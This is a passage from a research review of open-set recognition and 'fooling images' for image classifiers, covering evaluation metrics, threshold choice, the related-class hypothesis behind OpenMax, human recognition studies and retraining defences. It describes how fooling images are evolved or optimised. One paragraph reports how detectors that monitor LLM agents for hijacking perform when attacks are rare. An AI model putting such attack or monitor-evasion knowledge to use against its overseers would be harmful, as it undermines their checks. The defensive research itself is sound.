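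AUROC also ignores whether the classifier gives real images the right label. Dhamija and colleagues proposed a curve that includes this, the Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR). For each threshold $\theta$, it plots two rates against each other:

- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known images that get the right label with a probability above $\theta$
- the false-positive rate, which is the share of unknown images that get any known label with a probability of at least $\theta$

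Each rate uses only one group of images, so the groups' proportions in the test set don't affect it. Researchers still use the method, including Bahavan and colleagues in 2026.

Accuracy can fall quickly as the threshold rises. In one experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits and used handwritten Devanagari characters as the unknowns. With a softmax threshold that let in 10% of the characters, the network labelled 90.1% of the digits correctly. At 1%, that fell to 7.8%, and at 0.1% it was zero. When the unknowns were CIFAR-10 photographs, the network still labelled 92.9% of the digits correctly with 1% of the photographs let in. The detector's usefulness therefore depends on what it has to reject and how many mistakes the operator can accept.

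### Choosing a threshold in advance

None of these measures gives an operator a threshold to use. Boult returned to this problem with Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*. They criticise researchers for tuning thresholds on the test set and propose choosing one on separate data. For each threshold they calculate

$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha \cdot \text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{URR}(\theta)$$

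Accuracy at a given threshold can be scored as $\alpha\,\mathrm{CCR} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{URR}$, where CCR is the correct classification rate, URR is the share of unknown images that the detector rejects, and $\alpha$ is a weight that usually matches the expected share of known images. The researcher finds the threshold that maximises this score on validation photographs and a stand-in set of unknowns, then tests the same threshold on different unknowns. The score on that test is called operational open-set accuracy.

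This measure still needs a baseline. In Bendale and Boult's mix, where $\alpha$ would be 0.625, a detector that rejected everything would score 0.375, higher than the 0.357 that AlexNet would score without a threshold.

The choice of stand-in set can matter more than the choice of detector. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) chose one threshold for ResNet-50 using OpenImage-O, a general collection of photographs, and another using 21K-P Hard, a set of ImageNet categories that closely resemble the known ones. They then tested both thresholds on plant photographs from iNaturalist. PostMax, one of the detectors, divides the top class score by the overall size of the network's features.

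| Detector | Threshold from OpenImage-O | Threshold from 21K-P Hard | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.848 |
| PostMax | 0.762 | 0.571 | 0.882 |

The first two columns of figures show operational accuracy. PostMax was slightly better than softmax with one stand-in set and much worse with the other. PostMax has the better AUROC, but AUROC doesn't reflect this poor result because it doesn't involve choosing a threshold. ResNet-50 was an extreme case; on Hiera-H, a newer and more accurate network, PostMax stayed ahead with both sets.

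Mislabelled test images are one reason accuracy is hard to measure. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit that found over 40% of the 21K-P sets overlapped with the known ImageNet classes. A detector may be right to accept an overlapping image, but the calculation counts this as an error. The chain-link fence pattern, which people can recognise, causes the same problem in a set of fooling images.

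These experiments used ordinary photographs, but the lesson applies to fooling images too. Bendale and Boult recommend tuning OpenMax on a sample of open-set photographs, and a threshold that works well on those may work poorly on an unfamiliar attack.

An operator can set the threshold without any unknown images by choosing what share of real images to reject. *AgriSense* (2026), a study of plant-disease recognition, sets its threshold at the 5th percentile of confidence on validation images and keeps it fixed. It warns that accepting 95% of the validation images doesn't guarantee accepting 95% of new ones. The gap can be large if the threshold comes from the training images, which a network tends to handle better than new ones. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated that way rejected real images 1.94 times as often as intended, so a planned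 5% would become nearly 10%. OpenMax also fits its means and outlier curves to training images, so it may have the same weakness.

Chance in the choice of reference images matters as well. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, repeatedly resampled the images that a detector learns from and measured how much each score moved. If $T$ is the standard deviation of an image's score $s$ across these samples, the probability that the image ends up on the other side of threshold $t$ is roughly

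$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|s - t|}{T}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image one $T$ from the threshold has about a 16% chance of getting the opposite verdict, and one at two $T$ has about a 2% chance. For a detector that measures distance to the nearest class mean, $T$ shrinks with the square root of the number of reference images in the class. In a collection of skin-lesion images, the largest class had 4,693 reference images and the smallest had 80, so with the same spread, scores for the smallest class would be nearly eight times as unstable. A stable verdict can still be wrong, however. If a fooling image lies well inside the accepted region, the detector will accept it whichever sample it learned from.

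*ASAT* (2025) uses human labels for some of the incoming images to adjust both the score and the threshold during use, with the aim of keeping the false-positive rate below a set limit. This should help with gradual changes, but it protects less against a new attack because people can't label the fooling images until they arrive.

### When fooling images are rare

Three in eight images in the OpenMax test were unknown, a far higher proportion than most classifiers are likely to meet in use. The proportion determines how many of a detector's rejections are correct. If $p$ is the share of fooling images, the formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives

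$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,r}$$

Here $c$ is the share of fooling images that the detector catches, and $r$ is the share of real images that it wrongly rejects. Take a detector that catches 90% of fooling images and rejects 5% of real ones. Out of 100,000 images, it would produce these results:

| Share of fooling images | Fooling images caught | Real images rejected | Correct rejections |
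|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 33,750 | 3,125 | 91.5% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row, so its AUROC would be the same. If one image in a thousand is a fooling image, the detector would have to lower the share of real images it rejects from 5% to about 0.09% for half of its rejections to be correct.

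*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors in a different field, which monitor AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of the cases were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. That percentage also depended on which harmless cases the test included, since the detector flagged some kinds much more often than others. For fooling images, the equivalent of those harmless cases would be unusual real photographs, such as close-ups of textures or pictures with several objects.

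How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an image is rejected. If the system just asks the user for another photograph, rejecting 5% of real images may be tolerable. If a person has to inspect every rejected image, then at the rates in the last row of the table, they would look through about 55 real photographs for each fooling image they found. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes the same point about software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, where even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than doctors can handle.

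## Do fooling images lack the background and other features of their class?

OpenMax can reject a fooling image if its class scores form an unusual pattern for its label. Bendale and Boult expect such patterns because the search for a fooling image aims to raise only one class's score, not the other scores that usually rise with it. The claim that a fooling image labelled "hammerhead" lacks the sea around a real hammerhead sounds similar, but it is about the picture instead of the scores.

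Either claim could be true without the other. A hammerhead cut out and pasted onto white paper has no sea around it, but its fins may still raise the scores for other sharks. A pattern with a sea-blue background might raise the score for "starfish" and for no other sea creature. OpenMax does not test for a background, so only the claim about scores is directly relevant to why it works.

### The related-class hypothesis

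Bendale and Boult hypothesize that scores for related classes rise together because the classes share both direct visual features and contextual features, as sharks do with whales and large fish. They don't list these features, but fins would be a direct one and open water a contextual one.

Their main illustration shows class scores as coloured strips for four classes: baseball, hammerhead, great white shark and scuba diver. Each class has four strips, for its mean activation vector, a real photograph, a fooling image and an open-set image. The strips for the real shark photographs show high scores for sharks, whales and large fish together. Many of the strips for fooling images have dark blue lines, which mark very low scores.

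The strips illustrate the idea more than they measure it, because Bendale and Boult compare them by "visual inspection" and don't quantify how far the related scores fall short. They show one fooling image for each of the four classes and cover only the first 450 of the 1,000 classes. In ImageNet's standard order, these include "baseball" but not "ballplayer", the class whose score one would most expect to rise with it. The strips therefore hardly test the idea for baseballs, though they show it fairly well for sharks.

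OpenMax's success on 15,000 fooling images is broader but indirect evidence. The detector measures distance over all 1,000 scores at once, so any of them could cause a large distance. Suppose the mean vector for "hammerhead" has 12 for hammerhead, 8 for great white shark, 0 for baseball and 0 for robin. An image that scores 12, 0, 0 and 0 lacks the usual high score for the related class, great white shark. An image that scores 12, 8, −8 and 0 has that score, and only its baseball score is unusual. Both are 8 points from the mean in Euclidean distance. OpenMax could therefore catch fooling images because of very low scores for unrelated classes, even if their scores for related classes were normal.

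A class may also have more than one usual context. Bendale and Boult give the example of baseballs on desks and in play. A fooling image with no trace of a pitcher or a field could still resemble the photographs of baseballs on desks.

### Raising one class without its relatives

The last layer of a network computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the list of features for the image and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$. The scores of classes with similar weights tend to rise together. If two classes have weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them, moving $h$ by 10 in the direction of the first class's weights raises the first class's score by 10 and the second's by 6.

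A search that maximises softmax confidence has a reason to avoid that direction, however. The direction in which the logarithm of $p_i$ rises fastest is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_i}{\partial h} = w_i - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

The sum subtracts each class's weights in proportion to its current probability, so it pushes hardest against the most probable competing classes, which are often related to the target. Suppose hammerhead and great white shark have the weights above and share all the probability equally. The steepest direction is then $w_i - w_j$, and a step of $10(w_i - w_j)$ adds 4 points to the hammerhead and subtracts 4 from the great white. Evolution selects for the same quantity without calculating this direction.

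This partly supports Bendale and Boult. The search gains less from lowering a rival class's score as that class's probability approaches zero, which happens well before the score is unusually low. An image with a score of 20 for hammerhead, 12 for each of ten related classes and 0 for the other 989 already has a softmax confidence of 99.7%. A fooling image can therefore be labeled with near certainty and still have high scores for related classes. Because the search gains little by lowering the scores of classes that already have near-zero probability, the large dark areas in the strips are probably in part a side effect.

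The evolved patterns are some evidence that scores for related classes rise together. Nguyen and colleagues found that within one run, the best images for closely related classes looked alike. Three kinds of lizard shared one type of image, and three small, fluffy dog breeds shared another. A network can't give one image high confidence for all three lizards, because its probabilities sum to 1. But a few mutations were evidently enough to turn the best image for one lizard into the best for another. The simplest explanation is that the pattern raised all three scores and the mutations determined which was highest. It would also help explain why networks are difficult to fool with dog and cat patterns, where several breeds seem to share the probability.

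Zhou and Firestone also mention in passing that AlexNet labels a round golden blob "bagel" and ranks "pretzel" second. At 99% confidence in "bagel", "pretzel" must score at least 4.6 points lower, but it could still score far above every unrelated class. The ranking alone doesn't show whether "pretzel" scored as high as it would for a photograph of a bagel.

Bendale and Boult saw low scores in fooling images, whereas *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports raised scores for rival classes in ordinary unfamiliar photographs. But those figures are averages over all the other classes, so we can infer little from them about the related ones. On ImageNet, if the scores of ten related classes each rose by 5 points, the average over the 999 classes other than the top one would rise by only 0.05.

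The few highest scores should be more informative, because related classes are likely to be among them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) added some of the next-highest class scores to a detector that uses only the highest, choosing the number separately for each network. This lowered the false-positive rate by 6.73% on an ImageNet benchmark for out-of-distribution detection. The result supports using more than one score, but it doesn't show that the next-highest classes are unusual for fooling images.

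### What the evolved patterns contain

Many CPPN patterns have visible features of their class. Nguyen and colleagues report that the starfish pattern has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and that the remote control pattern has a grid of buttons. The blue is background, so at least some fooling images do include the background of their class. The search keeps any feature that separates one class from the others, so if water helps to identify a starfish, some blue gives an image an advantage.

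Fooling images for MNIST also contained class features. Patterns that LeNet labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Similar features appeared in 50 other runs. A handwritten 2 does have a bar near the bottom, but a person would also expect the curve above it. The search only has to produce the features that distinguish a class, so it can leave out the other features of a typical member.

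The distinguishing features also vary. Separate runs produced different types of image for the same group of related classes, so each class seems to have several sets of features that can fool the network. Blue water in one starfish pattern doesn't mean that all starfish patterns have it. Nguyen and colleagues give examples of class features and say they occur "often", but they did not count how often.

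Many patterns repeat one element. This could be an accident of the encoding, since CPPNs produce repetition easily. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the network on the edited images. The network's confidence fell slightly for many of them, so the extra copies had contributed to it.

When confidence is near 100%, a large fall in the score can lower it only slightly, so the copies may have mattered more than the test suggests. The test also used a selection of images and did not average over all the patterns.

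Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of an object. They cite earlier work in which images made to maximise a network's confidence had a fox's ears repeated across the picture. If the network had learned the structure of a fox, the extra ears should have lowered its confidence. On this account, a fooling image can have more copies of a class feature than a photograph does, but it lacks the arrangement that makes the features an object.

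Other kinds of fooling image have no visible class features at all. A black square with five coloured dots, like the sparse images Kumano and colleagues made, contains neither an airplane nor a sky. Gupta and colleagues also say that fooling images rarely contain class-relevant structure at any point in the search. Whether a fooling image has the features of its class therefore depends on how it was made.

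### Sparse images deep in the network

Images that lack visible features of their class can still have scores that look normal. In Kumano and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of VGG16's features, the sparse images lay near real photographs of their assigned class. The plot can't answer the question of related classes, though. The relative scores of ten classes can vary in nine independent directions and the plot shows only two, so the images could differ from real photographs in the other seven.

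Their second method gives stronger evidence because it matches a sparse image to one particular photograph $x_0$. Starting from a plain image $x_b$, it looks for changes $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x_b + \alpha) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1$$

where $\Phi$ gives the features in the second-to-last layer. The first term measures how far the features are from those of the photograph. The second term adds up the sizes of all the changes, which keeps most pixels at the background colour. Kumano and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00001.

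Every class score depends on the image only through these features. If the sparse image's features matched the photograph's exactly, all ten scores would match too, including those of related classes, and OpenMax would give both images the same result. The match is only approximate, and Kumano and colleagues did not run OpenMax on the images. Still, a search can target all the scores together, so it is hard to maintain that a fooling image must lack the related ones.

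The pixels didn't need to resemble the photograph. For a picture of a yellow car, the method produced a black image with some red and blue pixels, colours the photograph did not seem to contain. Both of Kumano and colleagues' methods altered some of the same positions, such as a spot on the left for cats and one on the right for deer.

CIFAR-10 is a small test of Bendale and Boult's hypothesis. It has only a few pairs of related classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck, while ImageNet has many dog breeds. Matching ten class scores is also easier than matching ImageNet's 1,000. The result shows that normal-looking features are possible without any visible object or background, but not that the evolved images in the OpenMax test had such features.

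### What people recognise in the patterns

People can independently check whether the patterns contain features of their class. Zhou and Firestone asked participants to choose between the network's label and a random one, and agreement with the network was 74%. Some of that agreement could have come from crude similarities, since participants might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for anything round and golden. The researchers therefore ran harder versions of the test.

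In one experiment, people had to choose between the network's first and second choices of label for an image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". For 71% of the images, most people still picked the network's first choice. In another, people saw eight images of coloured static with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static that matched best. They matched each of the eight images to its label more often than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone note that on very close inspection, many of these images have a small object-like shape near the centre.

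Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement for each version. The last column of the table, a further calculation from their figures, gives the share of images that people would have to recognise if they guessed at the rest.

| Task | Average agreement | Guessing | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
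| All 48 labels on screen | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Eight images of static | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |

The first three rows use the same 48 patterns. If people recognised some of them outright and guessed at the others, the share recognised would be the same in all three rows. It falls from 48% to 8%, so much of the agreement in the easiest version must come from people ruling out a label that obviously didn't fit. The main objection to forced choice as a measure of recognition is that the result depends heavily on which wrong answers are available.

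The two groups also summarise the 48-label version differently. Zhou and Firestone report that the network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues report that it ranked ninth on average, and that it wasn't the most popular choice for three quarters of the images. Both summaries are true of the same data, because the network's label tends to rank near the top but usually isn't first.

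The experimenter's choice of images matters as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five patterns for each class, and Zhou and Firestone used one of the five. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the class and which looked least like it. Other participants then labelled either the best or the worst patterns, choosing from four labels. Their agreement with the network was well above the 25% expected from guessing when they saw the best patterns and below 25% when they saw the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. One pattern labelled "penguin" may look somewhat like a penguin, while another looks more like something else.

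Agreement also depends on the method and the training data. In another experiment with ten labels, it averaged 26% for patterns that fool ImageNet networks and was close to the 10% expected from guessing for patterns that fool MNIST networks. It was no better than guessing for MNIST static and only slightly better even for MNIST patterns with bars in suitable places, so a feature that determines LeNet's label can mean very little to a person.

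Dujmović and colleagues then made their own static by gradient ascent on AlexNet and ResNet-18. People saw three of these images with photographs of the target class and had to choose the image that matched. They chose correctly at chance rates overall, and they matched no single image significantly more often than chance. The difference from Zhou and Firestone's result for evolved static suggests that evolution left traces of the object that gradient ascent did not.

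In the preprint of their paper, Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if the noise is visible, the image fools other networks too, and the network under attack recognises objects about as well as people do. The gradient-based static doesn't refute this, because nobody had selected those images for fooling several networks. Dujmović and colleagues also tested 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives shared some visible feature with the picture. So these images contained hints of the class, but the hints fitted other classes at least as well.

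The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognised most of the images. They compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and point out that a classifier can't express that difference because it has to pick the best label on its list, as the participants did. Dujmović and colleagues accept that some patterns share colours or curves with their class, but deny that people and networks use such features in the same way.

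Neither study provides much evidence about backgrounds, because participants labelled whole images and nobody asked them which part they had relied on. Someone who chose "starfish" could have used the orange shape, the blue around it or both.

### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

Experiments with real photographs show that backgrounds influence the label a classifier gives, though usually less than the object does. It can therefore matter whether fooling images have the background of their class.

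Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone labelled 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. Networks with ordinary ImageNet training made less use of this information, and labelled only 12% to 21% of images correctly when pieces of background covered the object.

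Misleading backgrounds had a larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. For about 35% of images, networks trained on the nine classes were right with the original background but wrong with a random one.

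They describe these 35% as images that require their background, which is probably too strong. A random background can push a network toward the wrong class, so the test doesn't show what would happen with no background. Cutting and pasting itself also lowers accuracy. When the new background came from another picture of the *same* class, the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained networks still fell by 11 to 21 points. A background from a random class lowered it by another 6 to 14 points.

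In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) covered the object in ImageNet photographs with a white patch and tested 32 networks on the remaining background. ResNet-18 chose the correct one of 1,000 classes for 0.9% of the images, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. A much larger network, trained on about a billion images, was correct for 5.9%. More capable networks classified more images correctly from the background alone, but they were also better at classifying images with the background removed.

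In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used an image-editing model to fill the gaps with plausible scenery, and checked each result by eye. Six representative networks identified the missing object's class in 13.3% of these scenes on average. The best of all 35 networks tested had the correct class among its top five predictions for about 40% of the scenes.

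The 13.3% is more than twice the highest of Sehwag and colleagues' figures. Some of the difference may come from the newer networks, and some from the editing. A white patch hides part of the scene and looks odd in a photograph, while a filled-in scene looks natural. Filling in could also leave traces of the object that a person checking the picture would miss. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that their editing may have introduced artefacts.

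They also tested objects without scenery by placing cut-out objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points, so a network that normally labels 80% of photographs correctly would still get about 64% to 68% right with no natural background.

Their analysis of wrong answers connects backgrounds to the related-class hypothesis. Bersch and colleagues measured how closely two classes are related by comparing the weights that networks use to score them:

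$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

This distance is an average over ten networks, which were first put on a common scale. When a network labeled an empty scene wrongly, its label was among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class about a quarter of the time, nearly nine times the rate for shuffled labels. For example, a network may label an empty stretch of sea as some other sea creature instead of "hammerhead".

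So in a real photograph, part of the support for related classes probably comes from the background. A fooling image without scenery would lose that part, as Bendale and Boult's argument requires. But features of the object, such as the texture that several lizards share, could still support those classes. A real hammerhead cut out of its photograph would also lose the background support.

Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects into scenes from other classes. The less the object's class had in common with the scene's original class, the worse the networks did, with a drop of 9 to 19 points from the closest matches to the most distant. All 35 networks showed this trend. In some scenes, however, mostly ones with people or man-made surroundings, objects from distant classes were easier to recognise. Bersch and colleagues don't know why. A detector that treats every mismatch between object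 and scene as suspicious would misjudge such cases.

### Why a missing background is not enough

Many real photographs have no natural background. A shop's picture of a remote control usually shows it on plain white, and a close-up of a lizard may show nothing else. Sehwag and colleagues dropped ImageNet photographs from their test if the object filled more than 70% of the frame, because there was too little background to study. A detector that rejected every image without scenery would reject all such photographs, including many that the classifier labels correctly.

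The same experiments provide the nearest evidence on product photographs. When Sehwag and colleagues put objects from VOC12, another photograph collection, on a white background, accuracy fell from 95% to 75%. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85%. Textured backgrounds lowered accuracy further, to 46% on VOC12 and 74% on Caltech101. A white background is therefore a fairly mild change, and the classifier would still be right about most of the images that such a detector rejected. Real product photographs may be easier to classify than these cut-outs on artificial backgrounds, because photographers light and frame the products for a plain setting.

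Checking whether an object fits its surroundings doesn't solve this, because on plain white there are no surroundings to compare it with. The system has to accept the remote control on white and reject the baseball pattern, also on white, so it has to tell them apart by the object itself.

A background doesn't show that an image is genuine either. The starfish pattern has blue around it, and an attacker could place any fooling pattern in a real photograph of the sea. The extreme case is the empty scenes that Bersch and colleagues made, which keep the whole background but lack the object. Networks still gave 13.3% of them the missing object's label. A detector that checked only for a suitable background would accept those labels, although a person would see that the object is missing.

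Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether fooling images lack contextual features. Bendale and Boult measured total distance, Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated elements but not backgrounds, and the background studies used real photographs. One test could match fooling images with photographs that have the same label and about the same top score, then compare their scores for the 25 most closely related classes, chosen using the distances from Bersch and colleagues. Evolved patterns, gradient-based static and sparse images would need separate results because their contents differ so much. A second test could place each pattern in front of both a typical scene for its class and a plain background, and measure how much the scene raised the related scores. Photographs of real objects on plain white would need the same test, to show whether low related scores are specific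 to fooling images or common to anything without a background.

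## Training a classifier to recognise fooling images

OpenMax leaves a trained network as it is and adds a check on its class scores. The alternative is to change the training so that the network itself learns to reject fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues tried the most direct way of doing this, which is to give fooling images a class of their own:

1. Train a network on the $n$ ordinary classes.
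2. Evolve CPPN images that fool it.
3. Add these images to the training data as class $n+1$ and train a new network.
4. Evolve images against the new network, add them to the same extra class, and repeat.

About half of the added images came from the last generation of each evolutionary run and half from the first. First-generation images are random CPPN patterns that evolution has not yet improved, so the extra class was partly a sample of CPPN images in general, whether or not they fooled a classifier.

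### Opposite results on MNIST and ImageNet

Nguyen and colleagues trained fifteen networks on MNIST, counting the original. The first retraining added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, about as many as it had of each digit, and each later round added 1,000. Newly evolved images fooled the last network as easily as the first, with a median confidence of 99.15%, although fooling images by then made up about a quarter of its training set.

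*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* lists the results for every network. The median fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but returned to 97.6% for the fifth and 99.96% for the eighth. Judged only by the first four networks, retraining would have seemed partly successful. Retraining barely changed accuracy on real digits, where the error rate stayed between 0.83% and 1.01%, compared with 0.94% for the original network.

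On ImageNet, retraining a classifier once made it much harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues added a class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Without that imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. On MNIST, over-representing the fooling class did not help.

The retrained ImageNet network also recognised nearly all the fooling images it had not trained on. Its error rate was 42.6% on the 50,000 real validation photographs, the same as before, and 41.0% when the validation set also included 2,000 fooling images. Both rates come to about 21,300 errors so, allowing for rounding, the network missed at most about 70 of the 2,000 fooling images.

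Resisting a new search is harder, because the search can adapt to the new network. If the fooling class takes all the probability that the target class doesn't, then at 11.7% confidence the target's score is only 2 points below the fooling class's. The search ran for 5,000 generations, as in the original attack, and a longer one might have closed some of that gap.

### Did the network learn a style?

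Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To find out what the retrained network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on PicBreeder. It labelled 45 of them (64%) as fooling images, although its training set contained no CPPN pictures of that kind.

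Those 45 answers are mistakes if a fooling image has to be unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the network had learned features common to CPPN images in general. The extra class supports this, because its random first-generation patterns had little in common with its evolved ones except the program that drew them.

The test had no comparison group, however. PicBreeder pictures are drawings, and the network might have put a cartoon or a logo in the fooling class too. It could have learned to recognise CPPN images, or just pictures that aren't photographs. In the first case, an attacker could get past it by switching to another generator. In the second, it would reject many harmless pictures. Nguyen and colleagues attacked the retrained network only with new CPPN images, so their results don't show which it learned.

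### Sparse images on another background

Kumano and colleagues tested the same defence on sparse fooling images, using VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. In each round they generated 6,000 images to attack the current network, each black except for 1 to 100 altered pixels. Not all of them fooled it. They added 5,000 of the images to an eleventh class for retraining and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

| Rounds of retraining | Real photographs labelled correctly | Held-out sparse images caught | New sparse images that succeeded |
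|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 99% |
| 1 | 77% | 100% | 62% |
| 2 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 78% | 100% | 35% |
| 4 | 79% | 100% | 19% |

In every round, the defence caught all the held-out images, which came from attacks on earlier networks. New attacks on the same networks still succeeded between 19% and 89% of the time, so testing only on the held-out images would have made the detector look perfect when it wasn't.

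The success rate fell over the four rounds, though not steadily. The fooling class had grown to 20,000 images by the end, compared with 5,000 in each ordinary class, so the imbalance may have helped, as it did on ImageNet. After the fourth round, no attack aimed at "dog" or "frog" succeeded, but 75% of those aimed at "car" did, so an attacker who can choose the label would choose "car".

Kumano and colleagues then attacked the same network with images of altered pixels on a white background, and 99% of these images fooled it. Four rounds of training had taught the network to reject dots on black, but this barely helped it reject dots on white. Kumano and colleagues note that a simple filter could remove sparse images, but these are only one kind of image that looks very unlike a photograph, and filtering out every kind would be difficult.

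### Retraining only the last layer

In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues tried the extra-class method on AlexNet and two newer networks. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using 10,000 images made to fool that network for training and another 2,000 for validation. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on real photographs had returned to its earlier level.

They then repeated the attacks. As before retraining, the CPPN search used the 2015 settings and the direct search used the enlarged ones. They gave SPOOF 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000, because confidence in its images was still rising at the old limit. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 target classes.

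| Network | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

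In eight of the nine cases, the median moved by less than 9 points, and in five of those it rose. The SPOOF rows aren't directly comparable because the second attack had three times the budget. Even with the larger budget, attacking all 1,000 classes of the retrained AlexNet took half an hour on an H200, and attacking ViT-B/16 took less than five hours.

The exception is ResNet-50 under direct evolution, where the median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. The attack still counted as successful for 35.4% of the classes, down from 96.4%. The mean confidence was 16.1%, so some classes must have stayed far above the median. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference, but ResNet-50 was already the hardest of the three networks to fool from random noise, which may be part of the reason.

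Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining with fooling images "offers no meaningful resilience". This is too broad, even apart from the exception. With the earlier layers frozen, retraining can't change an image's features, only the weights that turn them into class scores. If a fooling image and a photograph have nearly the same features, no choice of weights will give them very different scores. Retraining the earlier layers could separate the two images' features.

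The two experiments on AlexNet suggest that how much of the network is retrained matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network, which took about ten days, and the median confidence for CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, and the median fell from 90.8% to 84.0%. Both groups made the fooling class seven or eight times as large as an ordinary one. Their training images and software differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues' 2025 results are good evidence that a quick repair to the last layer doesn't work, but weak evidence against retraining the whole network, repeating the process over several rounds, or training with a different objective.

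### Outlier exposure

For the extra class to work, the network has to find something that all fooling images share. Training can aim for low confidence instead, by rewarding the network for spreading its probability evenly over the ordinary classes when an image belongs to none of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do this with a large collection of unrelated photographs, called outliers. For $K$ classes, the training minimises

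$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss for real images $x$ with labels $y$. The second applies to outliers $x'$, and its weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. With ten classes, the average in the second term is 2.3 if the network gives every class 10%. If it gives one class 99% and splits the rest equally among the others, the average is 6.1, so the loss heavily penalises confident answers on outliers.

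For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the classifier on eight other kinds of image, using softmax confidence as the detector's score. When the detector caught 95% of the unfamiliar images, the share of CIFAR-10 images it wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on average. The classifier's error rate rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers did better, with 6.15% of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged and an error rate of 4.26%.

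Some of this carried over to synthetic pictures. Although the outliers used in training were photographs, the share of real images flagged fell from 16.2% to 0.6% for computer-generated blobs. However, nobody had optimised the blobs to fool the network.

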